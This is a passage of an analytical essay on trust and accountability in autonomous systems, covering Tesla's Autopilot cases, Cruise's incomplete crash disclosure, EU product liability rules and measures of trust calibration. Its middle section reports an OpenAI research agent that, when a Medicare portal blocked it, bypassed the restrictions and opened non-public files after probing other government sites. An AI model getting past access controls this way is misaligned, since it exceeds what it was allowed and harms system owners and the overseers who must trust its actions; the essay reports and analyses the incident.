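Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The remedies in its recall report do not include renaming Autopilot. Tesla called the recall voluntary and said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. It accepted that in certain circumstances its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, which places more of the responsibility on Tesla, which designed the controls. When the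 agency closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update had solved the problem.

The investigation also raised doubts about Tesla's crash data. A Tesla can send a crash report only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna still works. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and its published crash rates typically count only those crashes. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 set off an airbag, so Tesla's rates leave out many crashes both with and without Autopilot. Even if the rates are accurate, comparing them with rates for all police-reported crashes could mislead readers.

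### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S, which was equipped with Autopilot, in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

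In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages: $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. This liability is a form of accountability, but the case also concerned what the driver believed about his car.

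The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it had no way to block Autopilot on roads like this one, no camera to check that the driver was watching, and no automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. On appeal, they say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing or presentation had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

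Tesla blames the driver's recklessness. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee overrode the driver-assistance features by steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator. It adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for hazards that aren't there. It also says that Tesla had provided extensive warnings and that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous.

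The strongest point in Tesla's favour is that the driver was pressing the accelerator, because a driver who controls the speed himself has taken over part of what the system does. But this doesn't establish what he believed, since a driver can press the accelerator and still expect the car to brake if something goes wrong. That expectation may make a driver more willing to look for a phone.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and on 9 November 2026 it was still urging the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

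Even if the verdict stands, it won't show how much the name contributed to the crash. The jury considered several alleged defects as well as the warnings, and its 33% figure is a judgement about responsibility, not an estimate of how much a different name would have reduced the risk.

### California's case over the marketing

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of using misleading terms in its advertising since May 2021, including "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* also quotes Tesla's marketing, which described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV said the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made these claims and still could not.

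Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the Autopilot name by not objecting to it for years, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*. A regulator's silence may matter legally, but it is not evidence that drivers understood the name correctly.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the name.

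In February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state and had avoided the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which includes the driver's task.

In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that buyers who sued over Tesla's self-driving claims could not sue as a class because they hadn't proved that they all saw the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. That lawsuit concerned a claim about the cars' hardware. Almost anyone who uses a feature learns its name, so a misleading name can affect drivers who never read the website.

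### Whether the name caused crashes

For a name to cause a crash, it has to give the driver a false belief, the belief has to make her less attentive, and her inattention has to cause the crash. The survey shows that names can change beliefs. NHTSA's review shows that in many crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to respond. But the survey didn't measure how anyone drove, and the review didn't measure what drivers thought "Autopilot" meant.

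The drivers in NHTSA's review may have been inattentive for reasons other than the name Autopilot. After thousands of uneventful miles, they could have come to trust the system whatever it was called. Tesla's weak checks on attention let them look away for longer, and people also look at their phones in cars with no automation. Every crash in the review involved a Tesla, so the review has no comparison group of drivers who used the same system under a different name.

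Owners may also lose their first impression as they learn how the car works. In the survey, 48% of drivers thought they could let go of the wheel with Autopilot and 27% thought so with Super Cruise, a gap of 21 points. If warnings and experience corrected the mistake for 80% of these drivers, a figure invented for illustration, the shares among experienced drivers would be 9.6% and 5.4%, a gap of about four points. But experience might instead strengthen the false belief, because most drives end safely.

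Insurance records can't isolate the effect of the name Autopilot either, because researchers can't use them to separate the effect of the system itself from that of other features. Teoh's slides include estimates of how insurance claims changed when Autopilot became available on the Model S, but he labels them "not a pure effect of Autopilot" because Tesla released other features at the same time.

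To test the name's effect directly, researchers could lend identical cars to new drivers, with "Autopilot" on the screen in half of them and "Driving Assistant" in the rest, and use cameras to record how long the drivers look away from the road. California's ban allows a weaker test, which compares how often Tesla's cars warn inattentive drivers before and after the name change. But many owners already know the old name, so this comparison could miss an effect on people who have never heard it.

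The evidence supports a firm conclusion about how the name Autopilot affected drivers' beliefs. The name plausibly contributed to some crashes too, but nobody has measured how many. California didn't need that number to act, because its case was about whether the advertising misled people.

### The people behind an underwater vessel

A driver who sees the name Autopilot is also judging the company that chose it. Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, found similar judgements in interviews about the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), an autonomous vessel under development for tasks such as research beneath Arctic ice, where no crew can repair it. Between November 2022 and March 2023, they interviewed 21 people who might one day work with the vessel, from fields including marine research, ship safety and offshore energy.

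These people wanted a reliable, understandable vessel with backup systems, but they also had requirements for its supplier. One said the manufacturer should have a good reputation. Another recommended large, established companies and wanted to be able to call the design team at any hour. Schmitz and Braun conclude that trustworthiness depended on technical performance and on the "credibility of human actors behind the system".

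The vessel had not yet earned credibility through use, so potential operators had to rely on other evidence. One kind was the supplier's reputation, which is reputed credibility. Some participants also wanted components that had worked for years in other vehicles, because that record would be evidence about the new vessel. The wish for round-the-clock support is also justified because operators would depend partly on the supplier's conduct. A supplier that answers the phone can help rescue a mission when something breaks.

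The sample was small and not representative, and participants described what they expected to want without having used the vessel. Ordinary travellers may have different concerns. In the online survey about driverless cars, willingness to ride was linked to the manufacturer's perceived competence but not significantly to its integrity. Professional operators may care more about a supplier's conduct because they expect to work with that supplier for years.

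Tesla's credibility was part of the problem because the company made conflicting claims. Its manual instructed drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while its marketing described trips that required no action from them, so even a driver who trusted Tesla had to choose which to believe. The Los Angeles Times article *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed for more than ten years that a Tesla can drive itself as safely as a human.

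## Accountability: Cruise's robotaxi crash and OpenAI's Medicare breach

A jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. But many failures of autonomous systems never reach a court, and the company may instead have to answer to a regulator, a parliament or the press.

In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise lost its permits three weeks later. In June 2026 a software agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website, and nobody outside the company knew for almost three months. In both cases, the way the company reported the failure caused further harm.

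### What makes someone accountable

People often call an organisation accountable when they mean only that it is well run. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that the concept now resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He developed a narrower meaning for public bodies in the European Union, and it also fits companies.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. Suppose a driverless taxi breaks a cyclist's arm. The operator is the actor and a road regulator is the forum. The operator must explain and justify its conduct, the regulator can ask questions and pass judgement, and the operator may face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relationship as accountability.

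Accountability requires only that consequences be possible. An operator that gives a convincing explanation and goes unpunished has still been accountable, because the regulator could have punished it. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain a failure in front of television cameras. The obligation to explain can be informal too, or even self-imposed.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires more than transparency. If an operator publishes every crash log on its website, no particular body has to read the logs or respond to them. The logs become part of accountability when a regulator uses them to question the operator.

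Accountability concerns what has already happened, but an operator that expects hard questions after a crash also has a reason to prevent one.

Bovens also describes two practical difficulties. The problem of many eyes is that an actor may answer to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. The problem of many hands is that so many people may have contributed to a decision that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it. A forum can get round the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation responsible, or its most senior person, or each individual for their own part.

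### What Cruise told the regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, a manoeuvre meant for minor crashes, and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She was severely injured.

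Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, but none of the staff who attended told the officials about it. They intended to let a video of the crash show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it.

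California's DMV, which also issues permits for driverless cars, gave a different account. It said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video the first time.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. So did its statements to journalists, which concentrated on the driver who had fled.

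Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to deceive them. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission is stronger evidence than Quinn Emanuel's finding, because it went against Cruise's interests, while Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise.

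### What it cost Cruise

Several forums imposed consequences on Cruise, and some of its own people lost their jobs.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| November and December 2023 | Cruise | Resignation of the chief executive; dismissal of nine other senior managers |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty of $112,500 |
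| September 2024 | NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Fine of $500,000, with prosecution deferred if Cruise kept to the agreement |

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise had lost a year to the crash while its rivals kept driving, so the crash probably contributed to GM's decision, but GM might have stopped anyway.

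The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02% of what GM had spent. A company that expected only fines of this size would have little financial reason to be open. Losing the permits was much more serious, because Cruise could not run a driverless taxi service in California without them.

### The harm from the car and the harm from the silence

The human driver caused the first collision. The Cruise car injured the woman further by dragging her, and this happened before anyone at Cruise spoke to a regulator.

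The incomplete disclosure also did harm by leaving regulators without a fact they needed to decide whether Cruise's other cars were safe. Those cars stayed on the road, though they used the same software and could have responded the same way to a similar collision. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

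All three of Cruise's financial penalties were for what it had told the authorities, not for the dragging, although Cruise reportedly paid the woman a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits both because it judged the cars unsafe and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It is therefore impossible to say whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had given a full account on the first day. A full account would, however, have avoided the false report and given the DMV less reason to doubt what the company told it next.

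### An agent in a government website

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had given an internal agent the routine task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It visited a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent bypassed the restrictions and opened non-public files. The breach happened on 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Canberra.

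The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

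The delay was longer than Cruise's. The table follows the news of the breach from OpenAI to the public, using Canberra dates.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June | n/a |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare's services | 10 September | At least 29 |
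| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

The two delays were different failures. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done until August, when it found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The records existed all along, but even a complete log can't help a forum if nobody looks at it. After finding the breach, OpenAI took another month to report it.

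The company then sent its report to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency involved, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. In the email, OpenAI explained that one of its models had found and exploited the weakness, and offered a briefing. But this was a public tip line, and OpenAI was reporting its own model's intrusion into a government system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-compiled news summary, reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. If so, the company had a much more direct way to tell the government.

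The government did not know about the breach during the 83 days before the email, so it could not repair the portal or check for other damage. Its own monitoring had also missed the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Questions and judgement without a legal duty

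After the breach became public, Albanese complained to Altman about the delay, and Altman acknowledged problems with OpenAI's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays a BBC report. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September and told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that its response was "not good enough".

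Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a government statement that "the disclosure was inadequate".

Two of Bovens's elements were much weaker than in Cruise's case. OpenAI had no clear legal obligation to report the breach. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that notifying the government was at their discretion, though both said they would welcome a law requiring it. The consequences were informal, and Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

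ABC News describes the legality of the breach as uncertain, while HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. HeadTopics also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The case had therefore not reached a forum that had the power to impose serious consequences.

| Element | Cruise | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | State and federal regulators, prosecutors | Australian government, parliamentary inquiry |
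| Obligation | Permit conditions and crash-reporting rules | No clear legal duty to notify |
| Explanation | Next day, without the dragging | By email after 83 days |
| Questions | DMV request for the full video | Complaint to Altman, parliamentary hearing |
| Judgement | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information | "Inadequate" disclosure |
| Consequences | Lost permits, penalties, lost jobs | Apologies, bad publicity, plans for new laws |

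People who followed the Medicare case in the news may overestimate how accountable OpenAI will be next time. They saw a prime minister rebuke the company and the company apologise. They could easily conclude from visible cues such as the apology and the hearing that the law had held OpenAI to account, because they could not see that it had no duty to report.

The Australian government also had to answer for its own conduct. It took nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, and it released almost 100 pages of emails and messages only after a senator asked for them. It has not published the findings of its review. Marles at first described the agent's visits to three other websites as "entirely normal". According to a later timeline in Information Age, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health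 and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. Both accounts may be accurate about what the agent obtained, but the timeline gives more cause for concern about what it tried to do.

### Australia's plans and the incentive to report

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose financial penalties and introduce a law in 2027. The proposed duties include security controls throughout a model's development, rapid notification of incidents and access for independent evaluators.

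Some of the recommendations are tentative. One is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Another is that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, defended the idea, saying nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

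A further recommendation is to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents. To see why, suppose that admitting an incident does a company 10 units of harm through bad publicity, that exposure by someone else does 20, and that the chance of exposure is 30%. The table uses these invented numbers to compare four sets of rules.

| Rules | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
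|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 10 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Fine of 20 for failing to report | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
| The same, plus a fine of 10 for the incident itself | 20 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |
| The same two fines, but no incident fine after a prompt report | 10 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |

When a company has no duty to report an incident, staying silent costs it less than reporting. A fine for concealment makes reporting cheaper, but adding a fine for the incident itself makes silence cheaper again, because a company that reports is certain to pay that fine. Waiving the incident fine for companies that report promptly restores the incentive to report.

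The disadvantage is that a careless company could escape punishment by reporting its failures quickly. The calculation also depends on fines being large enough to matter. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". The size of Cruise's penalties supports his point about fines, but the loss of its permits shows that a regulator can hurt a company without prosecuting anyone.

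### How much accountability matters to people's trust

Neither case shows how much accountability affected anyone's trust. No one measured how much of the loss of trust in Cruise was due to the dragging and how much to the incomplete disclosure. Duenser and Douglas's review found that researchers have studied accountability much less than transparency.

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, surveyed more than 450 people from over 30 countries. Participants read short descriptions of fictional products in pairs, such as a driverless lorry and a driverless overnight bus, and chose the one they would be more likely to trust. They could then explain their choices in their own words, and gave about 3,000 explanations.

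Inie sorted the reasoning into four types: "human favoritism", "black box", "OPSEC" (operational security), and "wicked world, tame computers". None is named after accountability, but this is weak evidence that people don't care about it. The descriptions presented the products' features, so respondents had little reason to think about which company would be responsible for a crash. They also had nothing to lose, because the products did not exist.

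The interviews about the underwater vessel suggest that accountability matters more to people who expect to depend on a particular supplier. Some of them wanted round-the-clock support, which would give them someone to question when the vessel failed but would not by itself ensure that the supplier faced consequences.

For a direct test, researchers could describe the same driverless taxi to several groups and vary only who is accountable for it. One group could read that the operator must pay for any injury and give its records to investigators, and another that the passenger accepts all the risk. The researchers would also have to measure how safe each group thought the taxi was, because people may take a company's willingness to pay as a sign that it expects few crashes.

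### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think that questions about trust in a machine are confused. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on an AI system but can't trust it. Ryan uses "reliance" to mean depending on something because one expects it to work, whereas studies of automation usually use the word to mean observable behaviour.

The distinction goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trust is the kind of dependence that another person can betray. Her example was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could use him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time.

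Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the rational account, a person trusts something if she has good reason to expect it to do what she needs. On the affective account, the trusted party must also act out of goodwill towards her. On the normative account, it must be able to have obligations and bear responsibility for meeting them. Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the rational account, but thinks that account describes reliance rather than trust. AI fails the other two because it has no goodwill and can't be responsible for what it does.

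He also has a practical worry that if people call machines trustworthy, they may blame the machine when it fails and forget the people who built and deployed it.

One reply is that Ryan defines "trust" more narrowly than people use it. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that a climber trusts her rope when she stops asking whether it will hold. She can do this without thinking that the rope cares about her. It is also useful for psychologists to ask operators how much they trust a pump, because the answers partly predict how closely the operators will watch it. The results would be just as useful if the psychologists called the attitude "confidence".

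Duenser and Douglas offer a compromise, the "duality of trust". They agree that technology can't betray anyone as a person can, but argue that trusting a technology combines relying on it with trusting its supplier. A taxi passenger relies on the car to brake and trusts the company not to hide a fault in the brakes. They also include procedural trust, which depends on whether laws and other controls limit the risk a person takes.

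Ryan's practical worry is reasonable even if his definition is too narrow. Albanese said that the agent in the Medicare case "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and his government called it a "rogue AI agent". These descriptions may be useful, but they can draw attention away from the company that ran an agent without its usual safeguards. On Bovens's definition, the agent can't be the actor. It might produce an explanation if asked, but unlike OpenAI, it has no obligation to justify itself and no career or money to lose.

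### Europe's new product liability rules

An injured person who wants compensation has to find someone legally responsible and then prove her case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes both easier for autonomous systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

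Both directives impose strict liability. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The revised directive makes several changes:

- Software counts as a product, including AI systems, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Under the old directive, it was unclear whether software alone could be a product.
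- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it came from an update, or from a missing security update, that the manufacturer controlled. A court also considers the effect of a product's ability to keep learning.
- Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm and the destruction or corruption of personal data files. The old minimum of €500 for property damage is gone.
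- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

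The directive also addresses the problem of many hands, because an injured person doesn't have to work out which of several firms wrote the faulty part before making a claim. If a driverless car injures someone because of faulty software, they can claim against the carmaker or the software supplier. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

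If a crash like Cruise's happened in Europe with a car sold under the new rules, the pedestrian could claim compensation even though she was neither a customer nor a passenger. Her lawyers could ask for the full video and the software's record of the collision, and a company that withheld them would risk having the court presume the car was defective.

The rules would not have helped in the Medicare case. Only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury, damaged property or lost data, and the agent read a government's files without destroying anything. The directive also doesn't require companies to disclose failures. Unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, a government may not know that an agent has read its files until the company running the agent reports it.

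## Designing systems whose perceived qualities match their real ones

Liability rules help people after a system has failed them, but designers can help people judge a system correctly before they depend on it. Lee and See call this aim appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

Increasing trust is a different aim from making trust accurate, and it can do harm. Suppose a diagnostic system's trustworthiness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a doctor's trust in it is also 0.8. If a designer adds a reassuring voice that raises her trust to 0.9, she now overtrusts the system, which is no better than before. If her trust had started at 0.6, the voice would have brought it closer to the right level, but only by luck, because it would also raise her trust in a much worse system. To calibrate trust reliably, a designer has to provide information that would be different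 if the system were worse, or improve the system until it deserves the trust people already place in it.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys attempts to calibrate trust. It excludes experiments that compared people's trust with and without an explanation without accounting for how good the system was. The survey kept 96 of the more than 1,000 papers it found.

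### Three ways to measure calibration

Liebherr and colleagues draw on this survey to describe three kinds of measure.

Relative measures compare people's trust in systems of different quality. For example, researchers could give one group software that is right 90% of the time and another group software that is right 60% of the time, then ask both to rate their trust from 1 to 7. If the averages are 6 and 5, people trust the better system more. Relative measures are the most common kind because they are easy to add to a study. But the ratings don't show whether 5 is too high for the poorer system or 6 is too high for the better one.

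Correlative measures show whether trust changes when trustworthiness does. For example, a user might rate her trust from 0 to 100 as her software's accuracy changes.

| Accuracy | Trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | Overtrust by 10 |
| 70 | 75 | Overtrust by 5 |
| 80 | 80 | None |
| 90 | 85 | Undertrust by 5 |

Her trust correlates perfectly with the software's accuracy but matches it at only one of the four levels. It rises by five points for every ten-point gain in accuracy, so she overtrusts the software when it is poor and undertrusts it when it is good. Real users may also react unevenly. Liebherr and colleagues cite research in which trust fell more after a drop in reliability than it rose after a comparable improvement.

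Behavioural measures compare people's actions with those of an ideal user, who would, for example, accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They show how well someone uses a system, but not why they use it that way.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a doctor uses software to decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. The software is right about 80 of them. She accepts 75 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones:

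over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = 15/20 = 75%

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers = 5/80 = 6.25%

There are only two possible answers, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong one. Her final decisions are right in 75 + 5 = 80 cases. She would have been just as accurate if she had accepted every answer without looking at the X-rays.

Matching the acceptance rate to the software's accuracy would not solve the problem, because people need to know when to accept an answer as well as how often. A colleague who accepted 80 of 100 answers at random would, on average, accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. He would also reject 4 wrong answers, so he would be right in only 68 cases.

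Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people received advice from an AI system. They call measures like these the traditional view. A drawback, which Schemmer and colleagues identified in 2023, is that the measures can't separate mistakes the software caused from mistakes the doctor would have made anyway. To separate them, researchers ask for her own answer before they show her the software's. Her results might look like this:

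| Her first answer | Software right (80 cases) | Software wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the software | 60, all kept | 10, all kept |
| Disagrees with the software | 20, of which she changes 15 | 10, of which she changes 5 |

In ten of the 15 cases where she accepted a wrong answer, she had already made the same mistake, so the software misled her in only five. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the software's. Relative AI reliance is the share of her wrong first answers that she corrects when the software is right, here 15/20 = 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right first answers that she keeps when the software is wrong, here 5/10 = 50%. The software still helps her overall, raising her number of right answers from 70 to 80.

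Researchers have not settled on one set of formulas. In one version that Raees and Papangelis list, over-reliance is the number of right first answers that the user changes to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by the number of cases where the user and the system first disagreed. For the doctor, this gives 5/30, or about 17%, compared with 75% under the traditional formula. Two studies could therefore report very different over-reliance for the same behaviour.

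All of these measures also need a known right answer. Generative AI tasks, such as drafting a letter, often have no single right answer, and Raees and Papangelis found little research on how to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI.

### Showing uncertainty case by case

If the software is right in 80 of 100 cases, the doctor can't tell from that figure which 20 answers are wrong. The software could help by showing its estimate of the chance that each answer is right. Suppose it correctly gives 60 answers a 95% chance and the other 40 a 57.5% chance. Then 57 answers in the first group and 23 in the second are right.

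If the doctor accepts the first group and decides the other 40 cases herself with 70% accuracy, she is right in 57 + 28 = 85 cases, five more than if she accepted everything. But X-rays that are hard for the software may be hard for her too. If she is right in only half of those 40 cases, her total falls to 57 + 20 = 77. The display improves her decisions only if she can do better than the software when its confidence is low, and only if its stated confidence is accurate.

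Raees and Papangelis report that showing a system's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, but they base this on a single experiment. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which users of a more transparent system were less able to detect and correct its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

Cognitive forcing has better support. It means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. For example, the software could hide its answer until a doctor has entered her own. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance.

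The disadvantage of requiring a first answer is the extra effort. People are more willing to check advice when a mistake would matter, as in an email to their boss. A designer could reduce the effort by requiring a first answer only when the software is unsure, though the request would then show that the software is unsure.

Across the 22 studies, some methods improved appropriate reliance, while others reduced it or made no difference. Twenty of the studies mostly tested lay people or online workers, and seven used simulated AI. A method that helps these participants may not help a doctor who reads X-rays every day.

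### Stating and enforcing operating limits

A system's errors may be concentrated in conditions that its makers can identify. Suppose software analyses 100 X-rays and is wrong about 15 of the 30 that show children, but only five of the 70 that show adults. The manufacturer could state in the manual that the software is only for X-rays of adults, or make the software refuse to analyse X-rays of children.

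Enforcing the limit protects even a doctor who trusts the software too much. If she accepts every answer it still gives, she accepts five wrong answers instead of 15. Her over-reliance rate rises from 75% to 100% because she accepts all five remaining errors, so a designer who looked only at that rate would think the change had made things worse. If she is right about 70% of the children without help, her overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86%.

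Auto GCAS enforces a limit by disabling itself when it can't verify its sensor data, whereas the Tesla in the Benavides case, according to the plaintiffs, had no way to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

Enforcement works only if the system can detect when it is outside its limits. Software that often mistakes small adults for children will refuse cases it could have handled, and its users may give up on it. Designers can also explain the limits before anyone uses the system. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) proposes calibrated trust as a benchmark for designing driving automation, including the tutorials and user guides that drivers receive beforehand. But a tutorial helps only drivers who pay attention to it and remember it.

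Enforced limits matter most when people hand over a whole task. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation, in which the user can accept or reject a system's advice, from delegation, in which the system works mostly on its own. A doctor can reject a system's doubtful diagnosis, but a passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't approve each turn. If the taxi can't drive safely in snow, it should stay off the road when it snows, even if the operator has explained its limits well.

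### Widening autonomy as a record accumulates

A designer can also give a system little freedom at first and more as it proves reliable. For example, a software agent that pays a company's invoices might at first need an employee to approve every payment. Later, it could pay invoices of up to €100 on its own, and then larger ones.

The length of the record should depend on how much risk the company accepts. By the same calculation as for robotaxi deaths, the company needs about 300 independent payments without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

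Those payments also have to resemble the ones the agent will make next. A perfect record with office supplies is weak evidence of how the agent will handle an invoice for €50,000, which is a more attractive target for fraud. A software update can also make the record less useful as evidence.

Employees who trust the agent will probably check it less, as operators of the simulated dairy plant did with their automation. The company should therefore require them to keep checking a random sample of payments. If they check one in ten, it takes about 3,000 payments to build a record of 300 checked ones.

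Liebherr and colleagues suggest a related approach in which the system explains less as the user's trust grows, and the user gives up some control. This would suit users whose trust is justified, but those who trust too easily would receive fewer explanations when they need them most. Tying the agent's freedom to its verified record avoids this problem. Liebherr and colleagues also suggest that systems could signal when people trust them too much or too little, which would help if the system could measure trust accurately.

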